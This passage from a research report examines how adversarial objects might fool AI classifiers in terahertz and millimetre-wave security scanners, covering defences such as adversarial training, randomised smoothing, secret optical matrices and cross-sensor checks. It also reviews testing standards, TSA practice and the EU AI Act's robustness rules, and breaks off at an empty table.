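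The digit classifiers used a single wavelength, but the UCLA explosives classifier in *Detection and imaging of chemicals and hidden explosives using terahertz time-domain spectroscopy* uses pulses that cover a band up to 4.5 terahertz wide. At the 77-gigahertz resolution of its short segments, a band that wide contains nearly 60 distinguishable frequencies. An attacker in a simulation can choose a separate value for each frequency, but a physical object's effects at different frequencies are linked. For example, a delay of τ changes the phase at frequency f by 2πfτ, so a delay that shifts the phase by half a cycle at 1 terahertz also shifts it by a quarter of a cycle at 0.5 terahertz and by a full cycle, which is equivalent to no shift, at 2 terahertz.

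Fabrication and set-up errors reduce diffractive networks' accuracy even on ordinary inputs. *Restricted Modulation Freedom Enhances Noise Robustness in Coherent Diffractive Optical Networks* mentions results in which accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. An adversarial pattern tends to tolerate less error than a digit, because its effect relies on many small contributions adding up as intended.

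Research on printed patterns for cameras gives an idea of what gets lost. According to *Targeted Adversarial Camouflage Texture for Fooling Object Detectors via Native Supervision Redirection*, printing a pattern and photographing it acts as a strong low-pass filter, meaning that coarse structure survives and fine detail fades. Terahertz waves filter out fine detail even if the manufacture is perfect. When a wave strikes a pattern head-on and the pattern repeats at a distance d shorter than the wavelength, the part of the field that carries the pattern fades with distance z as

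exp(−2πz·√(1/d² − 1/λ²)).

At a wavelength of 1 millimetre, the signal from a pattern that repeats every half millimetre falls to about one fifty-thousandth of its initial amplitude over a distance of one millimetre. A simulated attack that changes neighbouring pixels independently can therefore depend on detail that no receiver would pick up.

An adversarial object for a terahertz sensor may still be possible despite these obstacles. Most of them also exist in a milder form for cameras, and some objects fool cameras anyway. But because of these obstacles, the 20% accuracy in Li and Yu's simulation can't be used to estimate what a physical object would achieve.

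### Attacks in other sensing bands

Liu, Guo and colleagues showed in *X-Adv* that physical attacks can deceive software that detects prohibited items in X-ray images of baggage, including in tests with a commercial inspection system. This is stronger evidence than any terahertz or millimetre-wave result. It also shows that adversarial objects can affect sensors that do not record colour and surface texture. The result does not transfer directly to body scanners, because X-rays pass through objects that reflect or absorb millimetre waves and the two kinds of image have little in common.

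Thermal cameras are a closer physical match to passive terahertz imagers, because both detect heat radiation from the body. Dela Cruz and colleagues list many physical attacks on thermal cameras, some of which also work on visible-light cameras at the same time. But thermal cameras typically use wavelengths around a hundredth of a millimetre, more than a hundred times shorter than those of a 0.2-terahertz imager. Clothing that is opaque to a thermal camera is largely transparent to the terahertz imager, so an object that alters one image may not alter the other.

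For classifiers that identify substances, the nearest evidence comes from Raman and infrared spectroscopy, which also identify materials by their spectra. In *Vibrational Spectroscopy Can Be Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Osadchy and colleagues (2024) added artificial peaks to measured spectra. Both the conventional models and the deep networks they tried were vulnerable, and human experts had trouble noticing the changes. There is therefore no obvious reason to expect a terahertz spectral classifier to be immune.

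That attack changed the data, however, and the published summary mentions no physical sample, so the result belongs with those from simulated inputs. An attacker editing a spectrum can put a peak anywhere, but a real sample contributes its whole spectrum, along with the echoes and scattering that already interfere with terahertz measurements.

### Millimetre-wave images, April 2026

The most relevant new result concerns the kind of imaging that airports use. In *Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks*, Dorje, Madden and colleagues (2026) studied the step that turns received data into an image, which comes before any classifier. They tested ten reconstruction algorithms, five classical and five based on deep learning, and could manipulate the images from all ten to some degree.

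To measure the change they used structural similarity, which compares two images in small patches. For patches a and b with average brightnesses μ_a and μ_b, variances σ_a² and σ_b², and covariance σ_ab, it is

(2μ_aμ_b + k₁)(2σ_ab + k₂) / [(μ_a² + μ_b² + k₁)(σ_a² + σ_b² + k₂)],

where k₁ and k₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1, and images with no structure in common score close to 0. The manipulated images had an average similarity of only 0.22 to the true ones. When the researchers aimed for a particular false image, the result had an average similarity of 0.80 to that image.

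The learned algorithms were harder to manipulate than the classical ones. Their images kept an average similarity of 0.30 to the truth, compared with 0.14 for the classical algorithms. Dorje and colleagues call this surprising, since deep networks have a reputation for being easy to fool. The learned algorithms may be harder to manipulate because a trained network tends to produce images like those in its training set, which limits what an attacker can make it show.

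The averages make the comparison look cleaner than it is. Three of the five learned models worked only on simulated data, and the researchers trained the other two on simulated data themselves. Differences in the data could therefore explain part of the gap. The attack might also have been less suited to the learned models, in which case a better attack would narrow the gap. The overall average similarity score of 0.22 mixes two scales, because the scores for one type of manipulation cover only the area around the object, while the others cover the whole image.

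These results are harder to extend to a checkpoint. The researchers recorded real measurements in a laboratory but simulated the attacks by replaying the data, because they could not run a complete hardware test. They did not test any commercial scanners. They also assumed that the attacker fully knew the imaging system, including what it would receive during the scan. They argue that this is realistic in many situations, but it is a much stronger assumption than the ones under which most camera attacks failed on commercial cars.

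The example images look plausible to the eye, which is a reason for concern, but Dorje and colleagues also ran no threat recognition software on them. The similarity of 0.22 therefore can't be converted into a probability that a prohibited item would pass. A manipulated image can differ greatly from the true one and still trigger an alarm, particularly if the software has never seen anything like it.

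Still, the paper's simulations count against an earlier suggestion that high-resolution millimetre-wave imaging might by itself protect against this kind of interference. They also expose a weakness that a better classifier alone could not fix, because a classifier can only process the image it receives. On the ladder, the work lies between a simulated input and a laboratory demonstration, and it involves no fabricated adversarial object.

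### Has anyone used one?

No public report appears to describe anyone using an adversarial object to get a prohibited item through a checkpoint. Claims of "real-world" attacks on other AI systems also need checking. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews cases mainly from a public catalogue kept by the American non-profit MITRE. In some, academics attacked production systems without malice, which shows that an attack is possible but not who would want to carry it out. In others, the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted.

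*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, also from 2023, cites a joint effort by academics and industry that could not identify any real attacker who computed gradients. Smugglers can't retry easily or from a distance, as network attackers can, so gradient-based attacks are probably even rarer at checkpoints. Both papers are three years old, though, and describe what attackers had done by then, not what they can do.

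Few such incidents would be likely to reach the public record anyway. If an adversarial object worked, the scanner would raise no alarm and nobody would have a reason to look. Officers who found a prohibited item despite the object might never learn that something else the passenger carried was meant to hide it.

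## What defences exist, and do they hold against an adaptive attacker?

A successful adversarial object would leave little trace, so operators can't judge a defence by the absence of known incidents. Researchers have to attack the defended classifier, and the result depends on how strong their attacks are. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST (2025), describes a history of defences that looked strong against weak attacks and then failed against better ones. It cites one evaluation in which researchers got past 10 methods of detecting adversarial examples, and another in which attacks tailored to each defence got past 13 defences.

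NIST names three approaches that have held up: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification. Researchers developed all three mainly on digital classifiers of ordinary images, and no published study appears to have tested any of them on terahertz data.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training chooses the network's weights, θ, to keep the average loss low. Adversarial training instead lowers the average of the worst loss that an attacker could cause:

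min over θ of E [ max over δ in Δ of ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here ℓ is the training loss, E averages over the training examples x and their labels y, and Δ is the set of changes that the attacker may make. *CLIPAG* (2023) describes the problem in this form for photographs and gives an example Δ that lets each colour value change by up to 8/255 of the full range. The inner maximisation searches for the most harmful change to each example. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the changed example correctly.

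In adversarial training, nobody can compute the exact worst-case change to an input for a large network, so developers search for an approximation with repeated gradient steps. With ten steps, each weight update needs 11 gradient calculations instead of one, so training takes about 11 times as much computation. A weak search also gives weak protection, because the network never learns from harmful changes the search missed.

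Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually falls too. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. Under a standard set of attacks with a budget of 8/255, the robust models classified between 27% and 64% of the photographs correctly. On unaltered photographs, they scored 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points below ordinarily trained models of the same design. If a screening classifier lost five percentage points of accuracy, all through false alarms, officers would carry out 50 more searches per 1,000 people. The loss on scans may differ from the loss on photographs, however.

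More computing power alone is unlikely to solve the problem. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimates that the methods available at the time would need thousands of years on a leading supercomputer to match human robustness.

Adversarial training also protects mostly against the kind of change used in training, according to *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022). Ordinary data augmentation, which adds randomly altered copies of the training images, does not improve adversarial robustness. A network trained to resist tiny changes to each pixel may therefore have little protection against a manufactured object, which changes many pixels at once and by larger amounts.

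### Guarantees for small changes

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class comes up with probability p, which is more than one half. No change to the input with a total size ‖δ‖ below

σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can then alter the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the guarantee covers changes of size up to 0.58. It would cover changing a single pixel by half the brightness range, but not changing all 10,000 pixels of a small image by 0.01 each, which has a total size of 1. More noise extends the guarantee but makes the classifier less accurate.

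Formal verification proves mathematically that no change within a given set can alter the network's output. NIST lists heavy computation and poor scaling to large networks as the method's main limits.

### What a physical version would need

These approaches protect the numbers that enter the classifier. To protect against objects, training would have to search over changes to the scene and pass each one through the physics of the sensor. With s for the scene, P for the travel of the waves, D for detection and R for reconstruction, as before, the problem becomes

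min over θ of E_(s,y) [ max over u in S of E_c ℓ(f_θ(R(D(P(s, u, c)))), y) ].

Here u is a physical change, S is the set of changes a person could make, and c stands for conditions such as pose and noise. The formula averages over c because the attacker does not control it.

A developer would first need an accurate model of the sensor. A network trained on a faulty model, such as the first optical model at Utah, would learn to resist changes that the real sensor never records. The reconstruction method also matters, because Dorje and colleagues found learned methods harder to manipulate than classical ones.

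The model also has to run quickly. Suppose simulating one scan takes a second. Ten search steps for each of the 2,526 training images in the active terahertz study, repeated over 100 passes through the data, would take 29 days. Averaging over poses and noise would multiply that time.

Choosing S may be harder than building the sensor model. If S is too small, the network isn't trained against some changes that people could make. Making S too large lowers accuracy, because the network is also trained to resist changes that nobody could make. Screening authorities are better placed than academics to define S, because they know what officers find and can keep the details confidential. They could also limit the inner search to scans that contain a threat, since few harmless passengers want to set off an alarm.

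### Training for misalignment

The usual way to make a diffractive network tolerate shifted layers or a noisy detector is to train it on random errors, which protects against accidents. Soshnikov, Doskolovich and colleagues (2024), in *Designing robust diffractive neural networks with improved transverse shift tolerance*, write the aim as

min over θ of E_v [ ℓ(θ, v) ],

where θ now stands for the phase delays in the layers and v for their random shifts. The formula contains an average over v but no maximum. In each training step, the researchers estimate the average from four random shifts.

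In a simulation of a single-layer network for visible light, the ordinary design classified 94.7% of digits correctly without a shift, and the robust design 94.3%. At the worst shift of up to two pixels in each direction, accuracy fell to 56.5% for the ordinary design and 88.5% for the robust design.

As with the coverings in the explosives test, a good average can hide a bad case. If a network works at 99 of 100 equally likely shifts and always fails at the other one, its average error is 1%, but its error is 100% against someone who can choose the shift.

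Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of training at terahertz frequencies in *Anti-Interference Diffractive Deep Neural Networks for Multi-Object Recognition*. They built a network for 0.85-terahertz waves from two layers of tiny silicon pillars. It recognises the digits 0 to 5 when other digits, letters or items of clothing appear in the same picture. The table gives its simulated accuracy with errors in the set-up, where one pixel is 0.1 millimetres.

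| Sideways shift in each direction | Rotation | Shift along the beam | Accuracy without robust training | Accuracy with robust training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| 1 pixel | 1° | 0.1 mm | 82.1% | 87.4% |
| 2 pixels | 1° | 0.1 mm | 71.2% | 83.6% |
| 2 pixels | 1° | 0.2 mm | 67.6% | 81.5% |

In this simulation, the extra training did not reduce accuracy when everything was aligned, and recovered 14 percentage points in the worst case. The manufactured device classified 86.7% of 60 test scenes correctly, close to the 87.4% that a simulation of moving clutter predicted. With so few scenes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 76% to 93%.

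The clutter makes this a harder test than a lone digit, and the paper mentions security monitoring as a possible use. But the researchers did not test adversarial inputs. They placed the surrounding objects at random rather than searching for the arrangement that would cause the most errors.

*ReDON* shows a similar benefit for other faults. Large random errors in its layers' phase delays reduced the ordinary network's accuracy on clothing images to 76.3%. After training with simulated noise, the network stayed 91% to 92% accurate across the tested ranges of misalignment, readout noise and fabrication error.

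*Targeted search shows that random-device testing underestimates worst-case error* compares random and deliberate errors in simulated optical processors for physics calculations. The researchers trained 100 models on processors whose alignment errors stayed within set tolerances, then tested each model on 1,000 randomly drawn processors. For 97 of the models, none of these processors more than doubled the normal error. A deliberate search within the same tolerances found a processor that more than doubled it for 72 of the 100 models.

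In every comparison, further training on a mixture of random and deliberately chosen processors gave the lowest worst-case error found. This is adversarial training applied to hardware faults. The inputs stayed unaltered, so the results don't measure protection against adversarial examples.

### The optical processing unit

Another approach is to keep part of the classifier secret. Cappelli, Ohana and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness by Design through Analog Computing and Synthetic Gradients*, did this with an optical processing unit made by the French company LightOn, where several of them worked. The unit sends light through a material that scatters it in a fixed but random way, and a sensor records the intensity that comes out. For an input x, the result is

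m = |Ux|²,

where U is a matrix of random complex numbers set by the material. Its size can reach a million by a million. Nobody chooses the entries of U or stores them in a computer, so an intruder who copies the software does not get them.

The squaring helps to protect U. If the unit returned Ux itself, an observer could switch on one input at a time and read off the matrix column by column. Squaring leaves only the intensity, which contains no phase, so the observer has to work out the phases from many combined measurements.

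In the experiments, the unit sat near the end of an ordinary digital network for classifying photographs. The layers before it extracted features and reduced each to one of two values. A final digital layer used the scattered light to choose a class. Backpropagation through the unit requires knowing U, so the researchers instead trained the earlier layers with a random mixture of the final error, a method called direct feedback alignment.

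Against attacks that used gradients, the network with the real unit was 20 to 40 percentage points more accurate than a comparable digital network. Its accuracy on unaltered photographs did not fall. The paper calls these attacks white-box, but the attackers did not know U, so they had only partial knowledge of the system.

The researchers also tried attacks that need no gradients and instead query the classifier many times. With up to 15,000 queries per image, the best attack fooled the digital network on every photograph it had originally classified correctly. With a simulated optical unit, success fell to 70% on CIFAR-10 and 76% on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 categories.

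Some of the robustness had little to do with optics. Against attacks transferred from another network, the training method alone explained the improvement, and adding the optical unit to that training made the network slightly less robust. Against query attacks, a large part of the benefit came from reducing the features to two values, which a digital computer can also do.

### How long the matrix stays secret

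The secrecy of U depends on its size and on who has access to the unit. For a matrix of about 10,000 by 100,000, the paper estimates that recovering the entries takes 72 minutes with a relative error of 32%, and 16 times as long, about 19 hours, with an error of 8%.

These times overstate the strength of the tested defence, because its matrix had only 512 inputs and 8,000 outputs. If the paper's scaling rule holds down to that size, the 19 hours fall to a few minutes, plus calibration time. A larger matrix would give better protection. The operator can also change U, for example by using light of another wavelength, and then needs to retrain only the final part of the classifier.

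*ROPUST* (Cappelli, Launay and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up from the same company, combined the optical unit with adversarial training. According to the paper, hiding parameters on its own "falls short of adversarial training". The team replaced the last part of each of nine published, already robust networks with a version containing the unit. All nine became more accurate under four standard attacks on CIFAR-10, and only one lost noticeable accuracy on unaltered photographs.

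The team then tested what happens when an attacker has partly recovered U. They modelled the attacker's copy as

U′ = αU + (1 − α)R,

where R is an unrelated random matrix and α runs from 0 for no knowledge to 1 for a perfect copy. They also varied how many columns the attacker knew at all. Accuracy under attack dropped sharply once the copy passed a certain quality, so the protection does not fade gradually.

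The best recovery algorithm of the time did not recover the matrix accurately enough to cause that drop, because it reproduced the unit's outputs better than it recovered the matrix itself. Against an attacker with this partial knowledge of the matrix, Cappelli and colleagues still measured higher accuracy than for the same networks without the unit. This is a fair attempt at an adaptive test, which many defence papers lack. But the test covers only the algorithms of 2021, and a moderately better one could recover enough of the matrix to cause the drop.

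ROPUST's improvement against one query-based attack also did not depend on the optics. Retraining the last layer of a robust network on ordinary photographs gave the same benefit, and the team could not explain why.

The general objection to such defences is that gradient obfuscation makes a model's errors harder to find without removing them. NIST describes how researchers defeated several of these defences by replacing the hidden step with an approximation, and adds that recent query attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The LightOn defence resisted approximation better than those defences did, but 70% of the query attacks against it still succeeded.

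Secrecy may still protect a checkpoint better than an online service, because a traveller gets few attempts. That protection would depend on keeping control of the scanners, their software and any test access. All the LightOn experiments used small photographs, and nobody appears to have tested the defence on terahertz data.

### Noise in other analogue hardware

Analogue chips that compute with electric currents are noisy, and the noise can interfere with a carefully calculated attack. Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024), in *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, tested this on an IBM chip that stores a network's weights as the conductance of tiny devices. They describe the test as the first on real hardware of this type.

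The chip classified 84.3% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, about four percentage points below the original digital network. The researchers computed three types of attack on a software model of the chip, then ran the altered photographs on the chip. They counted only photographs that the network had classified correctly without an attack. The chip resisted all three types better than the digital versions did.

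The researchers then gave the attacker full access to the chip, including measurements from inside it. The attacks became more effective, although the chip remained more robust than digital hardware. An altered photograph computed this way is tailored to one chip, so it is less useful against many units at once. But the attacker still had to rely on estimated weights, and might have caused more errors with a better estimate.

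This protection, unlike the optical unit's secret matrix, depends on imperfections that engineers are trying to remove. Lammie and colleagues expect the protection to weaken as the devices improve, and suggest that designers could add suitable noise on purpose.

Noise does not combine well with every other defence. In *On Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks on NVM Crossbars*, Tao, Roy and colleagues (2021) simulated adversarially trained networks on similar analogue hardware. On unaltered photographs, the hardware's errors reduced these networks' accuracy by twice as much, on average, as that of ordinary networks. Under gradient attacks, the hardware improved accuracy by 5% to 10%, but only when the attack used a larger budget than the network had trained against.

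The simulated attackers also did not know about the analogue hardware. Tao and colleagues cite earlier work in which the benefit shrank considerably once the attacker had access to the hardware. Together, the studies suggest that noise makes attacks harder but does not replace adversarial training. None of them used terahertz data.

### Flagging abnormal inputs

A system can also check whether an input looks normal before accepting the classifier's output. Such a check would fill a gap in the UCLA explosives classifier, which has no category for unfamiliar substances. Huang and colleagues built a simple form of this check into their terahertz network by training it to scatter light from unwanted objects instead of directing it to one of the six digits.

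NIST has a similar project under way for real screening. *Sensing and Imaging of concealed objects*, updated in February 2026, describes tools that would detect in real time when images sent to threat recognition software differ significantly in quality from its training images. The same group has studied how changes in image quality affect such software. Its work covers several kinds of security imaging but gives no results for terahertz images.

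A basic version of such a tool could measure a few properties of each image, such as brightness, sharpness and noise. It would then calculate

d² = Σ_k ((z_k − μ_k) / σ_k)²,

where z_k is the value of property k, and μ_k and σ_k are its mean and standard deviation in the training images. If three properties vary independently and follow normal distributions, a threshold of 11.3 flags 1% of ordinary images. The operator must then decide what to do with one extra flagged passenger in every hundred, perhaps by repeating the scan.

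This protects well against a drifting transmitter, a dirty housing or a software update that changes the images, but it protects against an adversarial object only if the object noticeably changes the measured properties.

Detecting every adversarial example is much harder. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a good detector can be turned into a good classifier. Suppose a system accepts and correctly labels every ordinary input, and either rejects or correctly labels any input altered by up to ε. To classify an input x′ that someone has altered from an ordinary input x by up to ε/2, one can search all points within ε/2 of x′ for one that the system accepts. The search must succeed because x is one of those points. Any accepted point lies within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x, so its label is correct.

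The search would take far too long in practice, but the argument is a useful check on published claims. Of 14 published detectors, 12 had reported results that implied a classifier far more robust than any known. Their developers had most likely tested them against attacks that were too weak.

### Checks across views, frequencies and sensors

A screening system can also compare several measurements of the same person. If a scanner records two views, an object should appear at the same place on the body in both. If it measures at several frequencies, the delays should fit a single thickness of material. A second type of sensor can look for the same threat through a different physical effect.

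Comparing measurements across frequencies can expose edited data or a faulty receiver, because the altered numbers may not fit any real material. The comparison is less likely to expose a physical object designed to fool the system, because a real object produces physically consistent measurements. A second type of sensor offers more protection against such an object, provided that it can detect the threat.

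The benefit depends on whether the checks fail on the same items. Suppose each of two checks misses 10% of threats, and either one can raise the alarm. If their errors are independent, both miss

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01,

or 1% of threats. If one cause defeats both, every threat that the first check misses also gets past the second, and the pair misses 10%. The second check then adds nothing. For cases in between, let ρ be the correlation between the two checks' misses. The share that both miss is

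0.01 + 0.09ρ.

A correlation of 0.3 gives 3.7%, nearly four times the figure for independent checks.

Flagging a passenger when either check raises an alarm also increases false alarms. If each check wrongly flags 5% of harmless passengers and these errors are independent, together they flag 9.75%. Requiring both checks to agree would cut this to 0.25%, but if each check independently misses 10% of threats, the pair would then miss 19%.

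Two classifiers that read the same scan are unlikely to fail independently. NIST notes that different models often learn similar boundaries between classes, which is why an adversarial example computed for one frequently works on another. Two views from one scanner also use the same wavelength and show the same clothing. Sensors based on different physics have fewer weaknesses in common, but even a low correlation between their errors in everyday use is weak evidence that they would withstand an adaptive attacker, who would look for a change that affects both.

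In other fields, according to NIST, some studies find that models combining several types of data, mainly images and text, resist attacks better, while others show successful attacks on all the types at once. For terahertz screening, no published test appears to have measured how often two checks miss the same adversarial object, and multiplying the checks' separate miss rates cannot replace that measurement.

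## How are screening algorithms tested, and do the rules require adversarial tests?

Only testing can show whether two checks would miss the same adversarial object. The tests that screening authorities describe publicly mostly measure other things, such as whether a scanner finds known threats and whether its images remain good enough for the software. Neither the US policy that TSA describes nor the European Union's AI Act clearly requires anyone to attack an airport scanner's classifier before it enters service.

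### Real threats and standard test objects

NIST distinguishes two kinds of test. In the first, a threat-based test, people take actual threat objects through the equipment under typical working conditions. The test estimates how likely the system is to detect a particular object in a particular scenario. The estimate covers everything from the sensor to the officer, so it depends partly on the officer's skill. The drawbacks are that explosives are dangerous to handle, threats change over time and from place to place, and a reliable estimate needs many expensive trials.

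A short calculation shows how many. Suppose a tester wants 95% confidence that a scanner detects one object, in one scenario, at least 95% of the time. If the scanner catches the object in all n trials, the tester needs

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05,

which takes 59 trials. A single miss raises the number to 93. Showing a detection rate of at least 99% takes 299 trials without a miss. The count starts again for every other object and scenario.

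A laboratory test uses a standard test object instead of a threat and measures properties of the image. Every laboratory can use the same object, so testers can compare two products, or one machine before and after a repair. But testers still have to show that a measurement such as image sharpness is related to the probability of detecting a weapon. *Test Objects for the Accurate and Reproducible Evaluation of the Threat Detection* (Ely and Barry, 2020) examines this link for walk-through metal detectors, whose operators need to know that a machine that passes with the test object will also detect the real threat. The link is harder to establish when a trained classifier interprets the signal, because the classifier may respond to features that the test object lacks.

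### N42.59, a standard for the image

The laboratory tests for active millimetre-wave body scanners come from the standard ANSI N42.59. Work on it began in 2016. *Developing an ANSI standard for image quality tools* (2017) describes how a US government laboratory made prototype test objects for manufacturers and other experts to try in turn. The engineering association IEEE approved the standard in November 2024 and says it mainly concerns the quality of the data used for automated threat recognition. NIST's *IEEE N42.59 Working Group Received the 2025 IEEE SA Emerging Technology Award* (2025) describes it as the first imaging performance standard for millimetre-wave screening of people.

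NIST's *Science-Backed Standards Keep You Safer in the Skies* reports that TSA applies the standard in laboratory tests and plans to use it in airports too. When a supplier replaced a part, such as an antenna it could no longer get, TSA's explosives experts used to check the change with real and simulated explosives. They can now do less of this testing if measurements show that the images have not changed.

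The reasoning is that a scanner that detected threats before the repair will still detect them if its images are as good as before. This is sensible for known threats if the standard measures everything the software relies on. The argument is weaker for adversarial objects, which may exploit an image feature that the standard does not measure.

N42.59 also covers only the image, not the decision that follows. If a manufacturer changes only the threat recognition software, the standard's measurements stay the same, although the scanner may now miss different items. TSA made this kind of change in 2023 with a software update that reduced false alarms on existing scanners.

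Related standards state this limit explicitly. The International Electrotechnical Commission's *Active millimetre-wave systems for security screening of humans* (2024) sets no minimum for image quality or for the performance of automatic threat recognition. IEEE's *American National Standard for Evaluating the Image Quality of X-ray Computed Tomography* (2021) is the equivalent of N42.59 for baggage scanners that build three-dimensional X-ray images. It does not address whether a system can use its images to detect explosives automatically.

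Much terahertz equipment falls outside these standards. N42.59 and the IEC standard cover only active systems, while most terahertz systems in routine use are passive. The IEC standard also stops at 150 gigahertz (0.15 terahertz), below the 0.2 terahertz used by the camera in the Chinese study of concealed objects.

### What an average detection rate leaves open

Threat-based tests measure detection, but they usually summarise it as an average over a fixed set of trials. Suppose a hypothetical test runs 50 trials in each of 20 conditions, where a condition is one combination of object, clothing and pose. If the scanner detects the threat in 950 of the 1,000 trials, its detection rate is 95%. Assuming the trials are independent, the 95% confidence interval looks narrow, running from about 93.5% to 96%.

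Now suppose that all 50 misses occurred in the same condition, so the scanner caught every threat in 19 conditions and none in the twentieth. A smuggler who knows about the twentieth condition would get through every time, compared with 5% of the time for one who picks a condition at random.

The general limit is easy to derive. Let D be the average detection rate, w the share of trials in one condition and d the detection rate in that condition. The misses there can't exceed the total number of misses, so w(1 − d) ≤ 1 − D, which gives

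d ≥ 1 − (1 − D)/w.

If the average detection rate D is 95%, the detection rate for a condition that makes up a quarter of the trials is at least 80%. For a condition that makes up a twentieth of the trials, the lower limit is zero. The average gives no limit for a condition that the test leaves out.

An adversarial object is likely to present a condition that the test left out, because its maker searches for changes that the software handles badly. More trials of the same kind would narrow the interval around 95% but would not test that condition. Reporting the detection rate for each condition separately would expose the weak spot in the example, but it would not show how the software performs under conditions outside the test.

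Testers can learn about those only by searching for failures themselves. In an adversarial test, a team with a stated amount of knowledge, time and access tries to make the software fail, and the result is the lowest detection rate the team could produce. That rate is only an upper limit on the software's worst-case detection rate, since a more capable team might lower it further.

### How the United States describes its testing

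The United States recently gave a public account of its practice in a five-page paper submitted to a regional meeting of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel. *U.S. Transportation Security Administration Use Cases for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (20 May 2026) asks countries in North America, Central America and the Caribbean to consider a similar approach to synthetic data.

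Developers have few labelled images of real threats. Synthetic (computer-generated) images can fill the gaps, especially for rare or dangerous items. TSA is piloting a system that trains algorithms on synthetic images of baggage containing test objects. The agency also wants to supplement certification tests with such images. The paper favours images based on the physics of the scanner because testers can control them precisely and repeat the same experiment.

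Some of this material is already available outside government. FedScoop's *DHS taps dataset of baggage images to improve TSA scans* describes 250 synthetic X-ray images that the US Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, commissioned from the company Cignal.

Synthetic images are attractive for adversarial testing because a physics-based simulator can try thousands of variations without anyone handling explosives. A tester could also use the simulator to search for the worst variation instead of drawing variations at random, though the ICAO paper does not describe such a search. Simulated results can also be misleading, as they were with the Utah group's first optical model. If developers and testers use the same flawed simulator, the algorithm can learn the simulator's flaws and then score well on a test that shares them. Checking a sample of the simulated failures on a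 real scanner would guard against this.

The closest the paper comes to adversarial examples is a plan to check whether algorithms focus on actual threats and not on irrelevant details. It does not explain how. One common method blanks out part of an image, x, and records how much the classifier's threat score, s, changes:

Δ = s(x) − s(x with the part blanked out).

If blanking out the background changes the score as much as blanking out the weapon, the classifier has probably learned a shortcut, such as a pattern that happened to appear in most of the training images with weapons. Removing shortcuts makes a classifier more reliable and may prevent some attacks. But the check uses ordinary images, and a classifier that relies on the right part of every ordinary image can still give a wrong answer when someone deliberately alters that part.

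TSA and the department also plan to confirm that training data covers a wide range of scenarios, materials and types of passenger. This should reduce accidental errors, including those that affect some groups more than others.

These checks will matter for body scanners as well as baggage. TSA is developing AI-enhanced millimetre-wave detectors as alternatives to walk-through metal detectors. In *AI-Based Algorithms Elevate Airport Security Screening*, Ortyl, a chief engineer at the manufacturer Leidos, writes that deep learning lets millimetre-wave systems recognise the underlying characteristics of a threat instead of comparing images with stored templates. This may help with unfamiliar objects, but Ortyl gives no test results.

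The United States also stresses human oversight. Officers are to use AI tools to support their own expertise, and people handle complex or ambiguous cases. But officers using a body scanner check only its alarms, so their oversight does little against an object that keeps the scanner from raising an alarm.

The paper does not mention adversarial examples, but this is weak evidence about what TSA does. A short overview for a diplomatic meeting would be unlikely to list the attacks that testers try, and TSA would have good reason to keep such tests confidential. US policy, as the paper summarizes it, does not explicitly require adversarial tests. It directs agencies to manage risks, keep their data secure and monitor how their systems perform. An agency could reasonably conclude that these duties include adversarial testing, or that ordinary testing is enough.

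### What the EU AI Act asks of an airport scanner

The EU's AI Act names adversarial examples. Its Article 15 sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category with stricter duties. In the European Commission's published text, *Article 15*, the fourth paragraph covers errors and faults, and the fifth covers deliberate interference by unauthorised third parties. Protective measures must cover, "where appropriate", attacks that include "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

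A fabricated object seems to fit that description, since the wording does not limit inputs to digital files. Because the fourth and fifth paragraphs are separate, a manufacturer that trains its classifier to tolerate vibration and noise has taken a step towards meeting the fourth but may not have addressed the fifth.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not set a test, a budget for the attacker or a pass mark. Providers must declare their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use, but the article does not require them to declare accuracy under attack. It leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

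Article 15 does not apply directly to airport equipment. The Act's Annex I lists EU product laws in two sections. High-risk AI in products under Section A, such as lifts and medical devices, must meet Article 15. Section B begins with Regulation 300/2008, the EU's basic law on civil aviation security, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Only a handful of the Act's articles apply to high-risk systems under Section B, and Article 15 is not one of them.

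Article 102 does apply, and it adds a sentence to the aviation security law. When the European Commission adopts detailed rules on approving and using security equipment that involves AI, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems "shall be taken into account" (European Commission, *Article 102*). Those requirements include Article 15.

The European Commission regularly issues detailed rules of this kind. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2108* (2024), for example, made urgent changes in July 2024 concerning equipment that screens liquids. A future rule on AI-based body scanners could require manufacturers to show how their software copes with adversarial objects. But the Commission could also take Article 15 into account and decide that existing approval tests are enough. Even if it copied the article word for word, the phrase "where appropriate" would leave room to ignore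 adversarial objects.

The European Union changed the AI Act's application dates in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. It delayed the rules for high-risk systems partly because the technical standards were late, and manufacturers need those standards to know how to comply. The table uses the amended dates from ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*.

| Date | What starts to apply | Effect on airport scanners |
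|---|---|---|
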